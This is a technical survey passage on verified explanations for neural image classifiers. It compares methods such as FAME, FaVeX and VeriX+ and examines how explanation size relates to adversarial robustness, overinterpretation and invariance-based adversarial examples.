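The largest such set consists of the features with the smallest $c_j$, so sorting the features by $c_j$ gives a provably minimum explanation. In the five-feature classifier, the losses are 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the total may fall by up to 4. Freeing the three features with a loss of 1 lowers the total by 3. Freeing feature 2 as well would lower it by 5, so the minimum explanation is {1,2}. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own sum and limit, and sorting is no longer guaranteed to give a minimum explanation.

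### FAME: freeing features in batches

In an ordinary network, the effects of features do not simply add up. Two features may each be safe to free alone but not together, like features 1 and 2 in the five-feature classifier. An algorithm therefore cannot test all the features separately and then free every one that passes. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid this problem by replacing the network with an additive bound. For each rival class $i$, they calculate a number $b_i$ and contributions $c_{ij}$ such that, when only the features in $A$ can change, the rival's score minus the predicted class's score is at most

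$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}.$$

If $b$ plus the contributions of the features in $A$ is zero or less for every rival, it is safe to free all of $A$ at once. For example, if $b = -2$ for the only rival and four features contribute 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, the first three can all vary because they add up to 1.7, which is less than 2. The fourth would bring the total to 3.1, so it stays fixed.

With several rivals, choosing the largest safe batch is an NP-hard knapsack problem with one capacity limit per rival. FAME uses a greedy rule that repeatedly adds the feature that takes up the smallest share of its tightest limit. In a single round, the greedy rule was nine to thirteen times as fast as an exact solver, but its explanations were about six to nine features larger on average.

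If every pixel may change at once, the bound can be so loose that $b_i$ is already positive and FAME can't free anything. FAME therefore calculates the bound for a smaller region, in which only a limited number of pixels may change at once, and frees a batch no larger than that limit. It then recalculates the bound, letting the freed pixels vary along with a limited number of the others, and looks for another batch. On MNIST-CNN, repeating this reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122. Finally, FAME tests the remaining pixels individually with the same kind of bound.

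The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to this approximate bound. To measure how far it is from a truly subset-minimal explanation, Boumazouza and colleagues use adversarial attacks to identify pixels that the explanation must keep, then run VeriX+ with an exact verifier on the rest.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then exact refinement | Average "candidate set" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
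| MNIST-FC | 280.2 | 225.1 | 224.4 | 44.2 |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.8 | 122.1 | 113.5 | 104.1 |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.4 | 332.7 | 332.7 | 11.9 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.3 | 322.4 | 322.4 | 219.6 |

The paper describes 44.2 and 104.1 as the average distances to minimality on the two MNIST networks, but the exact refinement removed only 0.7 and 8.6 pixels on average. The larger numbers are easier to understand as worst-case gaps, which include every pixel that the attacks had not shown to be necessary. On GTSRB-CNN, the refinement considered about 220 such pixels per image and removed none. Either all those pixels were necessary or the verifier failed to settle some of the queries.

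On the MNIST networks, FAME followed by exact refinement gives explanations about 20% and 29% smaller than VeriX+ alone. If the exact verifier settled every query, both methods return subset-minimal sets, and the sizes differ only because each method finds different sets among the many possible. On GTSRB-FC, however, FAME's explanations are larger than those of VeriX+. Explanations on that network average 243 pixels after a single round of FAME and 333 after repeated rounds. Later rounds can only remove pixels from an explanation, so the two averages probably cover different images.

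Published explanation sizes can differ even for the same method. Boumazouza and colleagues report 280 pixels for VeriX+ on MNIST-FC and 160 on MNIST-CNN, while Wu and colleagues reported about 180 and 101 at the same ε. The networks share names but may have different weights, and the images or time limits may also differ. The gap between the two papers' VeriX+ sizes is larger than FAME's improvement over VeriX+.

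FAME's speed advantage is clearer. On GTSRB-CNN it took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 for VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied it to a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on CIFAR-10.

### FaVeX: explanations relative to a verifier

De Palma and colleagues speed up exact verification instead, with an algorithm called FaVeX. Their verifier uses branch and bound. When it can't prove a case directly, it splits the case in two, with a chosen ReLU unit on in one and off in the other. Successive queries usually differ by only one free feature, so FaVeX reuses the splits from the previous query. It also looks for adversarial examples by starting from the closest attempt so far and changing only the newly freed features. Bassan and Katz had used a similar search near an earlier example. FaVeX begins with binary search but switches permanently to testing features one at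 a time once it reaches one it can't free.

For the GTSRB network with 100 ReLU units, testing one pixel at a time took 688 seconds per image, binary search took 477 and FaVeX took 30. All three gave the same average explanation size, 287 pixels, because they used the same pixel order and the same verifier.

The results are different for large networks. De Palma and colleagues tested two convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify: CNN-3, with about 25,000 ReLU units, and CNN-7, with about 230,000. They allowed 60 seconds per query. On CNN-7, the deletion approach took more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 image and returned explanations averaging 731 pixels. The verifier did not find a single adversarial example, so every pixel was included because its query timed out. This result alone is compatible with any true explanation size from zero to 731 pixels.

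De Palma and colleagues therefore define a new kind of explanation that takes timeouts into account. It divides the features into three groups:

- free features, which the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the prediction;
- unresolved features, for which the verifier ran out of time;
- features with a counterexample, for which the verifier found an adversarial example.

The last two groups together form the explanation, which is still sufficient. Unlike in the usual definition, unresolved features continue to vary in later queries instead of being fixed again. This enlarges the region the verifier searches, so adversarial examples become easier to find. If the verifier resolves every query, no features are unresolved and the definition reduces to the usual one.

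| Network and data | ε | Ordinary explanation | New explanation | With a counterexample | Unresolved | Minutes, ordinary and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 247.8 | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 45 and 10 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461.0 | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 150 and 19 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452.0 | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 239 and 74 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 730.7 | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 425 and 109 |

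These are averages over ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7. The new explanations are less than 3% larger, take much less time to compute, and separate the pixels for which there is some evidence from those for which there is none.

A counterexample does not prove that a feature is necessary, though. De Palma and colleagues illustrate both definitions with a small network with nine inputs from breast-cancer data. The ordinary method returns features 6, 7 and 9, the last two because of timeouts. The new method returns those three and feature 8, for which it finds a counterexample, even though the other three are sufficient without it. The counterexample exists only because feature 7, which is unresolved, was also free to change. Fixing one unresolved feature might remove the counterexamples for many others, so the number of features with a counterexample is not a lower bound on the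 size of an explanation.

That number also depends on the search algorithm. On CNN-7 with MNIST, testing one pixel at a time gives 142 pixels with a counterexample and 315 unresolved ones. FaVeX, with the same verifier and traversal order, gives 207 and 249. Comparing two networks by explanation size therefore requires the same algorithm, traversal order, verifier and time limit, and preferably the same hardware. On a faster computer, the verifier could settle more queries within 60 seconds, so the explanation could shrink even though the network is the same.

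## Do more robust networks have smaller explanations in experiments?

Wu and colleagues tested this on two small MNIST networks, using VeriX+ to compute the explanations. The more robust network had smaller explanations on average in every group of images.

### A normal and an adversarially trained network

Both networks have two hidden layers of ten ReLU units. Wu and colleagues trained one normally and the other adversarially, with adversarial examples in its training data. They made these examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an image in small steps that increase the network's error. After each pass through the data, they attacked a random half of the training images this way and mixed the results with the other half.

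They then computed explanations at ε = 5% for original test images and for attacked ones. To avoid favouring either network, they created the attacked images by attacking a third network. The normal network correctly classified 93.76% of the original images and 23.66% of the attacked ones, compared with 92.85% and 82.66% for the adversarially trained network. Each mean and each ε-robust share in the table comes from a group of 300 images.

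| Images | Prediction | Normal: mean pixels | Normal: ε-robust | Adversarially trained: mean pixels | Adversarially trained: ε-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | correct | 177.20 | 4% | 128.22 | 52.3% |
| Original | incorrect | 398.85 | 0.3% | 311.14 | 2% |
| Attacked | correct | 466.30 | 0% | 298.57 | 6.7% |
| Attacked | incorrect | 562.07 | 0% | 536.41 | 0.3% |

The reduction in explanation size ranges from 5% for incorrect predictions on attacked images to 36% for correct ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches the network which pixels carry the key information, so it needs fewer of them.

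Distance to the decision boundary could also account for the pattern. The minimum explanation never shrinks as ε grows past the robust radius. If adversarial training moves the boundary away from most images, a bound of 5% exceeds the radius by less, and fewer pixels have to stay fixed. Distance would also account for the larger explanations of attacked images, since an attack pushes an image towards a boundary, and of misclassified images, if they tend to lie near one.

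### The images left out of the averages

The means exclude ε-robust images, whose explanations are empty. Adversarial training made these images much more common, so excluding them hides a large part of its effect. For correct predictions on original images, the ε-robust shares of 4% and 52.3% correspond to 12 and 157 of the 300 images, so the means probably cover the other 288 and 143.

Wu and colleagues do not give an average over all 300 images, but one can estimate it if the shares and the means refer to the same samples. Counting each empty explanation as zero gives $0.96 \times 177.20 \approx 170$ pixels for the normal network and $0.477 \times 128.22 \approx 61$ for the adversarially trained one. This is a reduction of 64%, compared with 28% when empty explanations are left out.

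Another drawback of comparing the networks row by row is that they classify different images correctly. The normal network is correct on only 24% of attacked images, while the other network is correct on 83%. Weighting the correct and incorrect groups by each network's accuracy avoids this problem. With empty explanations again counted as zero, the estimated mean on original images is about 184 pixels for the normal network and 79 for the other. On attacked images, the means are about 539 and 323. These estimates, which are also not in the paper, assume that each group of 300 images is typical of its kind.

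Part of this reduction comes from the rise in ε-robust images from 4% to 52.3%, which already shows that the second network is more robust at this bound. The pixel counts add information only about the images that are not ε-robust.

These explanation sizes add little information about how many pixels an attacker would have to change. A subset-minimal explanation of 177 of the 784 pixels implies only, by the bound $d \le m - |X| + 1$, that an attacker can flip the prediction by changing some set of at most 608 pixels, each by up to 5%. For an explanation of 128 pixels, the limit is 657.

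The experiment also compares only one network of each kind. Sampling different images probably doesn't explain the 49-pixel gap, because Wu and colleagues' averages for the normal network in three separate tables differ by only about 12 pixels. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. Boumazouza and colleagues' VeriX+ average for a network of the same name was about 100 pixels higher, about twice the gap between these two networks. Training several networks of each kind would show how much of the difference comes from adversarial training.

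### Foreign and misclassified images

Explanations also tend to be larger for images unlike those in the training data. Wu and colleagues gave a convolutional MNIST network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 GTSRB traffic signs. They cropped the photographs and signs to the size of the digit images and converted them to greyscale.

Wu and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well explanation size separates the digits from the foreign images. The AUROC here is the probability that a random foreign image has a larger explanation than a random digit, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. It was 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for the traffic signs. On both, explanation size did better than the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. They present this as an illustration of what explanations can do and say they are not trying to outperform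 the best detectors.

This was an easy test. Most of an MNIST image is black, so counting the pixels that are not black might also separate digits from photographs. The black background may itself make explanations smaller. If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, a black pixel can only get brighter, while a grey one can also get darker, so a photograph allows more changes that could flip the prediction. A harder test would use foreign images that look more like the training data, such as handwritten letters.

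Wu and colleagues tested whether explanation size and confidence together can identify misclassified images. They collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions from each of two data sets, MNIST and GTSRB. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the errors on 700 of each 1,000 predictions and tested them on the remaining 300. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each prediction according to the most similar ones in the training set, was right 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB. Other types of classifier did about as well.

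These accuracies do not show how much size contributes, because the paper gives none for classifiers that use confidence alone. The two measures performed similarly when used separately. Size also takes much longer to compute. VeriX+ took an average of at least 28 seconds per image on the small MNIST networks, while confidence requires no computation beyond the prediction itself.

Errors are also much rarer in practice than in a sample that is half errors. Suppose that 6% of predictions are wrong, as for the normally trained network above, and that the detector is right 82% of the time on both correct and incorrect predictions. Out of 1,000 predictions, it would flag about 49 of the 60 errors and 169 of the 940 correct predictions, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged predictions would be errors.

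### Sparser attributions after adversarial training

Other experiments have tested larger networks, but with explanations that carry no guarantee. An attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction, and it is sparse if a few features have most of the total score. The usual measure of sparseness is the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for sparser attributions.

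*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses five data sets to compare normal training with training against L∞ attacks. It also tests L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of a network's weights. The attributions in the table come from Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

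| Data set | Rise in Gini index, adversarial training | Rise in Gini index, L1 regularisation | Accuracy lost through adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% |
| Mushrooms | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% |
| Spam | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% |

Adversarial training made attributions sparser on every data set. On the last two, which are tabular, the model was a logistic regression, and L1 regularisation worked almost as well. L1 regularisation had much less effect on the image networks.

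For models with a single layer, Chalasani and colleagues explain the result mathematically. Let $w$ be the weights, and let $y$ be 1 or −1 depending on the true class. The worst L∞ attack moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which reduces the margin of a correct prediction from $y\,(w \cdot x)$ to

$$y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises every weight in proportion to ε. A feature with a weak statistical link to the class does not improve the margin enough to offset this penalty. Chalasani and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that adversarial training on average shrinks the weights of features whose link to the class is weaker than ε.

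Sparser weights can make a verified explanation smaller without making the prediction more robust. Suppose a linear classifier has ten features that may each change by up to 0.1, and its score can fall by up to 0.5 without changing the prediction. If every weight is 1, each feature can lower the score by 0.1. Any five features can then vary without changing the prediction, so the other five form an explanation, and flipping the prediction requires changing six. If instead one weight is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5, the nine features with small weights can together lower the score by only 0.45, so the remaining feature is an explanation by itself. But changing that one feature can lower the score by 0.55, which is enough to flip the prediction.

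Both classifiers' weights add up to 10, so both predictions flip once every feature can change by slightly more than 0.05. The sparser classifier therefore has a smaller explanation and the same robust radius in L∞, but an attacker needs to change only one of its features, compared with six for the other classifier.

Two studies from 2026 examine the effect in deeper networks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared networks on the same 1,000 images per data set, all of which every network classified correctly. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that a network classifies correctly, and the Gini index is computed on the plain gradient of the predicted class's score. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet.

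| Data set | Gini index, normal and adversarial training | Robust accuracy, normal and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 and 0.74 | 9.5% and 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 and 0.68 | 4.8% and 54.3% |
| ImageNette | 0.51 and 0.53 | 1.6% and 12.2% |

Sparseness rose least on the data set where robustness also rose least. This is weak evidence of a link, because there are only three data sets and the attacks used in training were much smaller on ImageNette (1/255, compared with 0.1 on the other two).

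Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made attributions less stable relative to the network's output. An attribution could change even when the class scores barely changed, so a concise attribution may highlight different pixels in two nearly identical images. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training reduced this instability and preserved most of the gain in sparseness.

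In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per setting and also analysed existing ImageNet networks. Training with larger L∞ bounds produced sparser gradients on both data sets. One of their measures, the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold, could rise just because all the values shrink, but the Hoyer index, which does not depend on the overall size of the gradient, showed the same trend.

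Training against L2 attacks, by contrast, did not increase the Hoyer index, probably because it penalises the gradient's L2 norm, whereas training against L∞ attacks penalises the L1 norm. CLEVER pairs the norms in the same way. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have an L2 norm of 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.4, so only training against L∞ attacks favours the sparser one.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this argument for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where data and width grow to infinity and the attack bound shrinks to zero. The proof covers a training objective that is only loosely equivalent to ordinary adversarial training.

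If sparseness depends on the norm used in training, concise attributions are not a general sign of robustness. The same may be true of verified explanations. Wu and colleagues tested only one adversarially trained network and measured its explanations in L∞, so their experiment doesn't show whether training against L2 attacks would also shrink explanations.

### How many neurons a robustness proof needs

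Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, measured conciseness inside the network. To prove that an image is ε-robust, a verifier calculates the range of values that each neuron in the last hidden layer can take. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a small set of these neurons that is sufficient for the proof, meaning that the verifier still succeeds when the layer's other neurons are disconnected from the output. Their algorithm ranks the neurons by how much they could affect the result and discards the less important ones in batches. The sets it returns are sufficient, but not always the smallest possible.

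They compared normal training with three robust training methods: PGD; CROWN-IBP, which trains a network to be easy to verify; and COLT, which combines adversarial and verifiable training. The table gives the results for 500 test images per network, at ε = 0.02 for MNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Data set and training | Neurons in last hidden layer | Images proved robust | Mean neurons needed | Median |
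|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 256 | 297 | 2.23 | 2 |
| MNIST, PGD | 1,000 | 410 | 5.57 | 3 |
| MNIST, COLT | 250 | 447 | 7.37 | 6 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 128 | 482 | 5.84 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 100 | 255 | 10.38 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 100 | 235 | 8.04 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, COLT | 250 | 265 | 9.12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP | 256 | 265 | 5.30 | 3 |

On MNIST, all three robustly trained networks need more neurons for an explanation than the normal one, but on CIFAR-10 they need fewer. Most of the networks also differ in the width of their last hidden layer. The normal and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks both have 100 neurons in that layer. The PGD-trained one needs fewer of them, but the verifier proved slightly fewer of its predictions robust.

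Banerjee and colleagues' MNIST averages may be misleading because they include only images that the verifier proved robust. For the normal network these are the 297 easiest to prove, while the robust networks' averages also cover harder cases. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, left robust images out. Because every image in Banerjee and colleagues' averages was proved robust at the ε in question, its verified explanation at that ε has zero pixels, so the number of neurons measures something different from explanation size.

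Banerjee and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affect the most important neuron in each proof. In their examples, proofs for normally trained networks depended partly on background pixels, while proofs for PGD-trained networks depended on them less. Training with CROWN-IBP removed most of the background from the maps, but also some meaningful parts of the object. Maps for networks trained against larger perturbations also used fewer pixels. These findings agree with the results on attributions, although they rest on visual inspection of selected images.

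### Explanation size, robust radius and margin

These experiments all compare averages between networks or groups of images. None compares explanation size with the robust radius, or with a certified lower bound on it, for each image, so they don't show whether the images with the smallest explanations in a given network are the most robust.

The experiments also do not test whether explanation size predicts robustness better than the logit margin, the gap between the network's two highest class scores before it converts them into probabilities. For a linear classifier with two classes and no limits on the feature values, size adds no information beyond the margin. The weights are the same for every input, so the margin determines both the L∞ radius and the minimum explanation size at a given ε. In a neural network, the effect of each pixel varies from image to image, so size could add information.

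The small MNIST network would suit such a test. If the L∞ radius is between 0% and 10% and the verifier settles every query, binary search locates the radius to within 0.1 percentage points after seven queries in which all the pixels may change. These queries may be slower than those with some pixels fixed, but Wu and colleagues needed an average of 437 checks to compute one explanation on that network.

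## When does a small explanation go with a fragile or wrong model?

A classifier that gives every input the same answer has the smallest possible explanation for each prediction, the empty set, because the prediction stays the same however much the input changes. A classifier that labels every MNIST image as a 1, for example, is ε-robust at every image for every ε, but it is wrong on almost nine images in ten.

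With real-valued features, only a constant classifier has an empty explanation at every input. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this by taking two inputs that receive different predictions and moving along the straight line between them. The prediction must change somewhere on that line, and an input at that point is not ε-robust for any ε above zero, so its explanation is not empty. But on a finite set of test images, a useful classifier can have an empty explanation for every image.

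The definitions of sufficient and contrastive sets do not refer to the true class. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes a prediction that is constant throughout the region around an input from one that is correct throughout that region. Explanation size concerns only the first kind of robustness. Reporting accuracy alongside size would expose a classifier that always predicts the same class, but not one that gets the right answers for a bad reason.

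### Rulers and other spurious marks

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a cancer classifier that did well in tests but relied on the rulers in some of the photographs. Dermatologists had put the rulers there because they already suspected cancer.

Suppose a network predicts "cancer" whenever it detects a ruler. Some of the ruler's pixels then form a sufficient set, which may be very small. If no 5% change in brightness can hide the ruler, the prediction is also ε-robust at 5%, and its verified explanation is empty. The network has high test accuracy and the smallest possible explanation, yet it misses a tumour photographed without a ruler. Someone could find the problem by looking at which pixels are in the unbounded explanation, but not from the number of pixels or from the empty verified explanation. A network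 that uses only one pixel is worse still, since it behaves like the rule that copies one feature, and both its explanations have size one.

### Overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues looked for a less visible version of this problem, in which a classifier is confident about parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They call it overinterpretation. Their explanations are sufficient input subsets (SIS), which they found for CIFAR-10 in three steps:

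1. Mask one pixel at a time by replacing it with the average value over all images, always choosing the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least.
2. When every pixel is masked, restore them in reverse order.
3. Stop when the network's confidence in its original prediction reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

At that threshold, the average set contained less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of 1,024 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept the 5% of pixels that remained longest in each test image and masked the rest. The table gives the accuracy of three types of network.

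| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network trained on selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The networks were almost as accurate on images reduced to 5% of their pixels as on the full images, and on average they were slightly more confident. Four people who classified 100 of the reduced images were right only 19% of the time, compared with about 94% for people who see full images. On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to be 90% confident, and many of these pixels were near the edges of the picture. In a picture of a pizza, they showed mainly the plate and the table.

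Carter and colleagues take the last column of the table as evidence that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the data. But the original network chose those pixels, so the choice may itself reveal that network's prediction. In their own experiments, ResNet20 networks trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for ResNet20 on full images, so the selection must have passed on some of what the ResNet18 had learned. This objection doesn't affect the finding that the original networks are confident about images that people can't recognise.

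Adversarial training does not seem to prevent overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues found similarly sparse, unrecognisable sets of pixels for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, although they support this only with example images.

### Masking is a different test from ε

A set of pixels that is sufficient under masking preserves the prediction on one altered image, where every other pixel is set to the mask's value. A verified explanation preserves it under every change of up to ε to the other pixels. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a classifier's output depends on one pixel, whose value is 0.9, and is "no" only if that pixel is between 0.6 and 0.7. Masking the pixel with 0 leaves the output at "yes", so the empty set is sufficient under masking, but lowering the pixel by 0.25 changes the output to "no". If the output is instead "yes" only if the pixel is above 0.5,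 no change of up to 0.25 can flip it, but masking does.

The small sets that Carter and colleagues found cover only one replacement for the missing pixels, so they are not verified explanations and don't certify robustness at any ε. They are closer to the original, unbounded definition of a sufficient set, but much weaker, because that definition requires the prediction to hold for every replacement.

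The relationship between size and error also depends on the definition of an explanation. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. But in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found that the sets were larger on average for misclassified ImageNet images in all 15 networks they tested. One ConvNext network needed 12.2% of the image when it was wrong and 7.5% when it was right. Wu and colleagues' verified explanations were also larger for errors.

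The two masking studies use different criteria, which may explain the disagreement. Carter and colleagues include only images that the network classifies with confidence above a set threshold, and the masked image must reach the same threshold. Kelly and colleagues require only that the predicted class still ranks first. An uncertain error should then need many pixels, because another class scores almost as high, whereas a few misleading pixels may be enough to produce a confident error.

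Kelly and colleagues also found that larger networks tend to have smaller sets. The average set ranged from about 5% of the image for one ConvNext network to 25% for an older Inception network. They suggest that the small sets may be a sign of overfitting, but also that set size seems to indicate how well a network classifies masked images. The second suggestion is nearly true by definition, because a small set means that the network's answer stayed the same when much of the image was masked.

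### When the true class changes and the prediction does not

A very short explanation can prove that a classifier is wrong on some input. Suppose a set of features $S$ is sufficient for the prediction but does not determine the true class. Then some input matches the original on $S$ but belongs to a different class, and the classifier gives both inputs the same prediction. For example, if 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 are sufficient for the prediction "3" however much the other pixels change, and changing only those other pixels can turn the image into an 8, the classifier will misread that 8 as a 3. A classifier that is always right can't have explanations shorter than the smallest set of features that determines the true class.

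*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an input within ε of a correctly classified original that people assign to a new class, but for which the network's prediction stays the same. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance from an image to the nearest image that people would put in a different class. If a network classifies the original correctly and is robust to changes larger than $\varepsilon^*$, it must misclassify that nearest image, so increasing robustness beyond this distance necessarily increases error.

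To find invariance-based examples on MNIST, their algorithm takes a digit and searches the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then makes the original more like that image. The L0 version tries changing only some groups of pixels, to alter as few as possible. Forty people judged the results, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 L0 examples. The successful examples changed 25.9 pixels on average. At an L∞ bound of 0.4, the algorithm succeeded for 37% of images, and an author working by hand succeeded for 88%.

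Robust networks did worse than an undefended one on images altered so that people read them as a different digit. On the L0 examples, the undefended network matched the new human label 80% of the time, a network trained against L∞ attacks 56%, and one trained against L2 attacks 27%. On the L∞ examples with a perturbation limit of 0.4, the figures were 51%, 16% and 19%, respectively.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified robust network. For 87% of MNIST test images, it provably gives the correct label under every L∞ change of up to 0.4, so its verified explanations for these images are empty. On 100 invariance-based examples within that bound, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 examples made by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but changes of up to 0.4 can turn one digit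 into another.

Using a smaller ε only partly solves the problem. Even networks trained against L∞ changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than the undefended network. The right bound also varies with the image and the kind of change. Tramèr and colleagues alter a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways that have the same L2 size. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that hardly alters the photograph's appearance. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, and no single L2 bound separates the two. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

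Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off in another MNIST network. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples from 0% to 88.9% but lowered it on invariance-based ones from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79.0% and 71.0%, a better balance but below the best figure for each. They also found that the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues often doesn't change the digit as intended, so people have to check its labels.

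Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only vision task on which networks were robust to large changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that leave a network's label the same.

### What a proof at one input leaves open

Izza and Marques-Silva object to a different inference, that a whole classifier is robust because it has been proved robust at sampled inputs. They trained a linear classifier on five points with a single feature. It outputs class 0 below about 0.6946 and class 1 above. The training point closest to this boundary is 0.7, so all five points are ε-robust for ε up to about 0.005. An input at 0.6946 is not robust for any useful ε, but testing only the training points would not show this.

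They also searched 13 binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only a few values, for pairs of nearby inputs that receive different predictions. In every network they found such a pair differing in one feature, usually within seconds. Unlike an ordinary attack, this search chooses both inputs, and neither has to resemble a real digit or photograph.

A proof of local robustness at one input holds for that input, so Izza and Marques-Silva go too far when they conclude that claims of certified robustness are wrong and that efforts to prove local robustness are misguided. The mistake is to extend the proof to inputs that nobody tested. Every useful classifier also needs boundaries between its classes, so fragile inputs are unavoidable. For example, a small change should be enough to change the predicted class of an image halfway between a 3 and an 8.

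Izza and Marques-Silva argue against considering only inputs likely to occur in practice, because the distribution of inputs has to be inferred from a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and an unlikely input can still occur. The same limits apply to explanation sizes. Their average over a set of test images describes the classifier only near similar inputs, and a system may receive different ones.

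### Training a network to give short explanations

If developers treat short explanations as a sign of quality, they may train networks to produce them. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, introduce sufficient subset training (SST), in which a network outputs a prediction and a set of features meant to be sufficient for it. Their motive is partly computational. For ReLU networks with $n$ features, they prove that even approximating the smallest robust sufficient set to within a factor of $n^{1/2-\delta}$, for any $\delta > 0$, is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. Each training step works as follows:

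1. The network reads an input and outputs its prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every feature. Features with a score of at least 0.5 form the set $S$.
2. The algorithm keeps the features in $S$ and changes the others. In the robust version, it uses a PGD attack limited to ε. Other versions set these features to a fixed value or draw them at random.
3. The network makes a prediction for the altered input.
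4. The algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises a different prediction on the altered input. The third penalises large sets by adding up the feature scores. The coefficients $\lambda$ and $\xi$ weight the last two terms.

The table gives the results of the robust version at ε = 0.12. Faithfulness is the share of test images for which an attack on the features outside the set did not change the prediction. The last two columns give results for the SIS method on ordinary networks.

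| Data set | SST: set size | SST: faithfulness | Change in accuracy | SIS: set size | SIS: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 points | 2.35% | 98.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 points | 0.87% | 84.64% |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 points | 0.15% | 77.32% |

SST was far faster than the methods that search for a set after training, because it needs only one run of the network. But its sets are not proven sufficient, and on ImageNet almost one in five failed against the attack. The MNIST figures also look optimistic. For an ordinary network, holding about 18 pixels fixed was supposedly enough for 98% of images, whereas Wu and colleagues' verifier needed an average of 177 pixels on their normally trained network at ε = 5%. The networks differ, and the two values of ε may not be on the same scale, but an attack that missed many adversarial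 examples could also explain the gap.

Size in SST also depends heavily on how the algorithm changes the other features. On MNIST, the average set had about 11 pixels with the robust version, 5 when the other pixels were random and 186 when they were zero. Within one version, the developer can make the sets smaller by raising $\xi$, but this also makes them less faithful.

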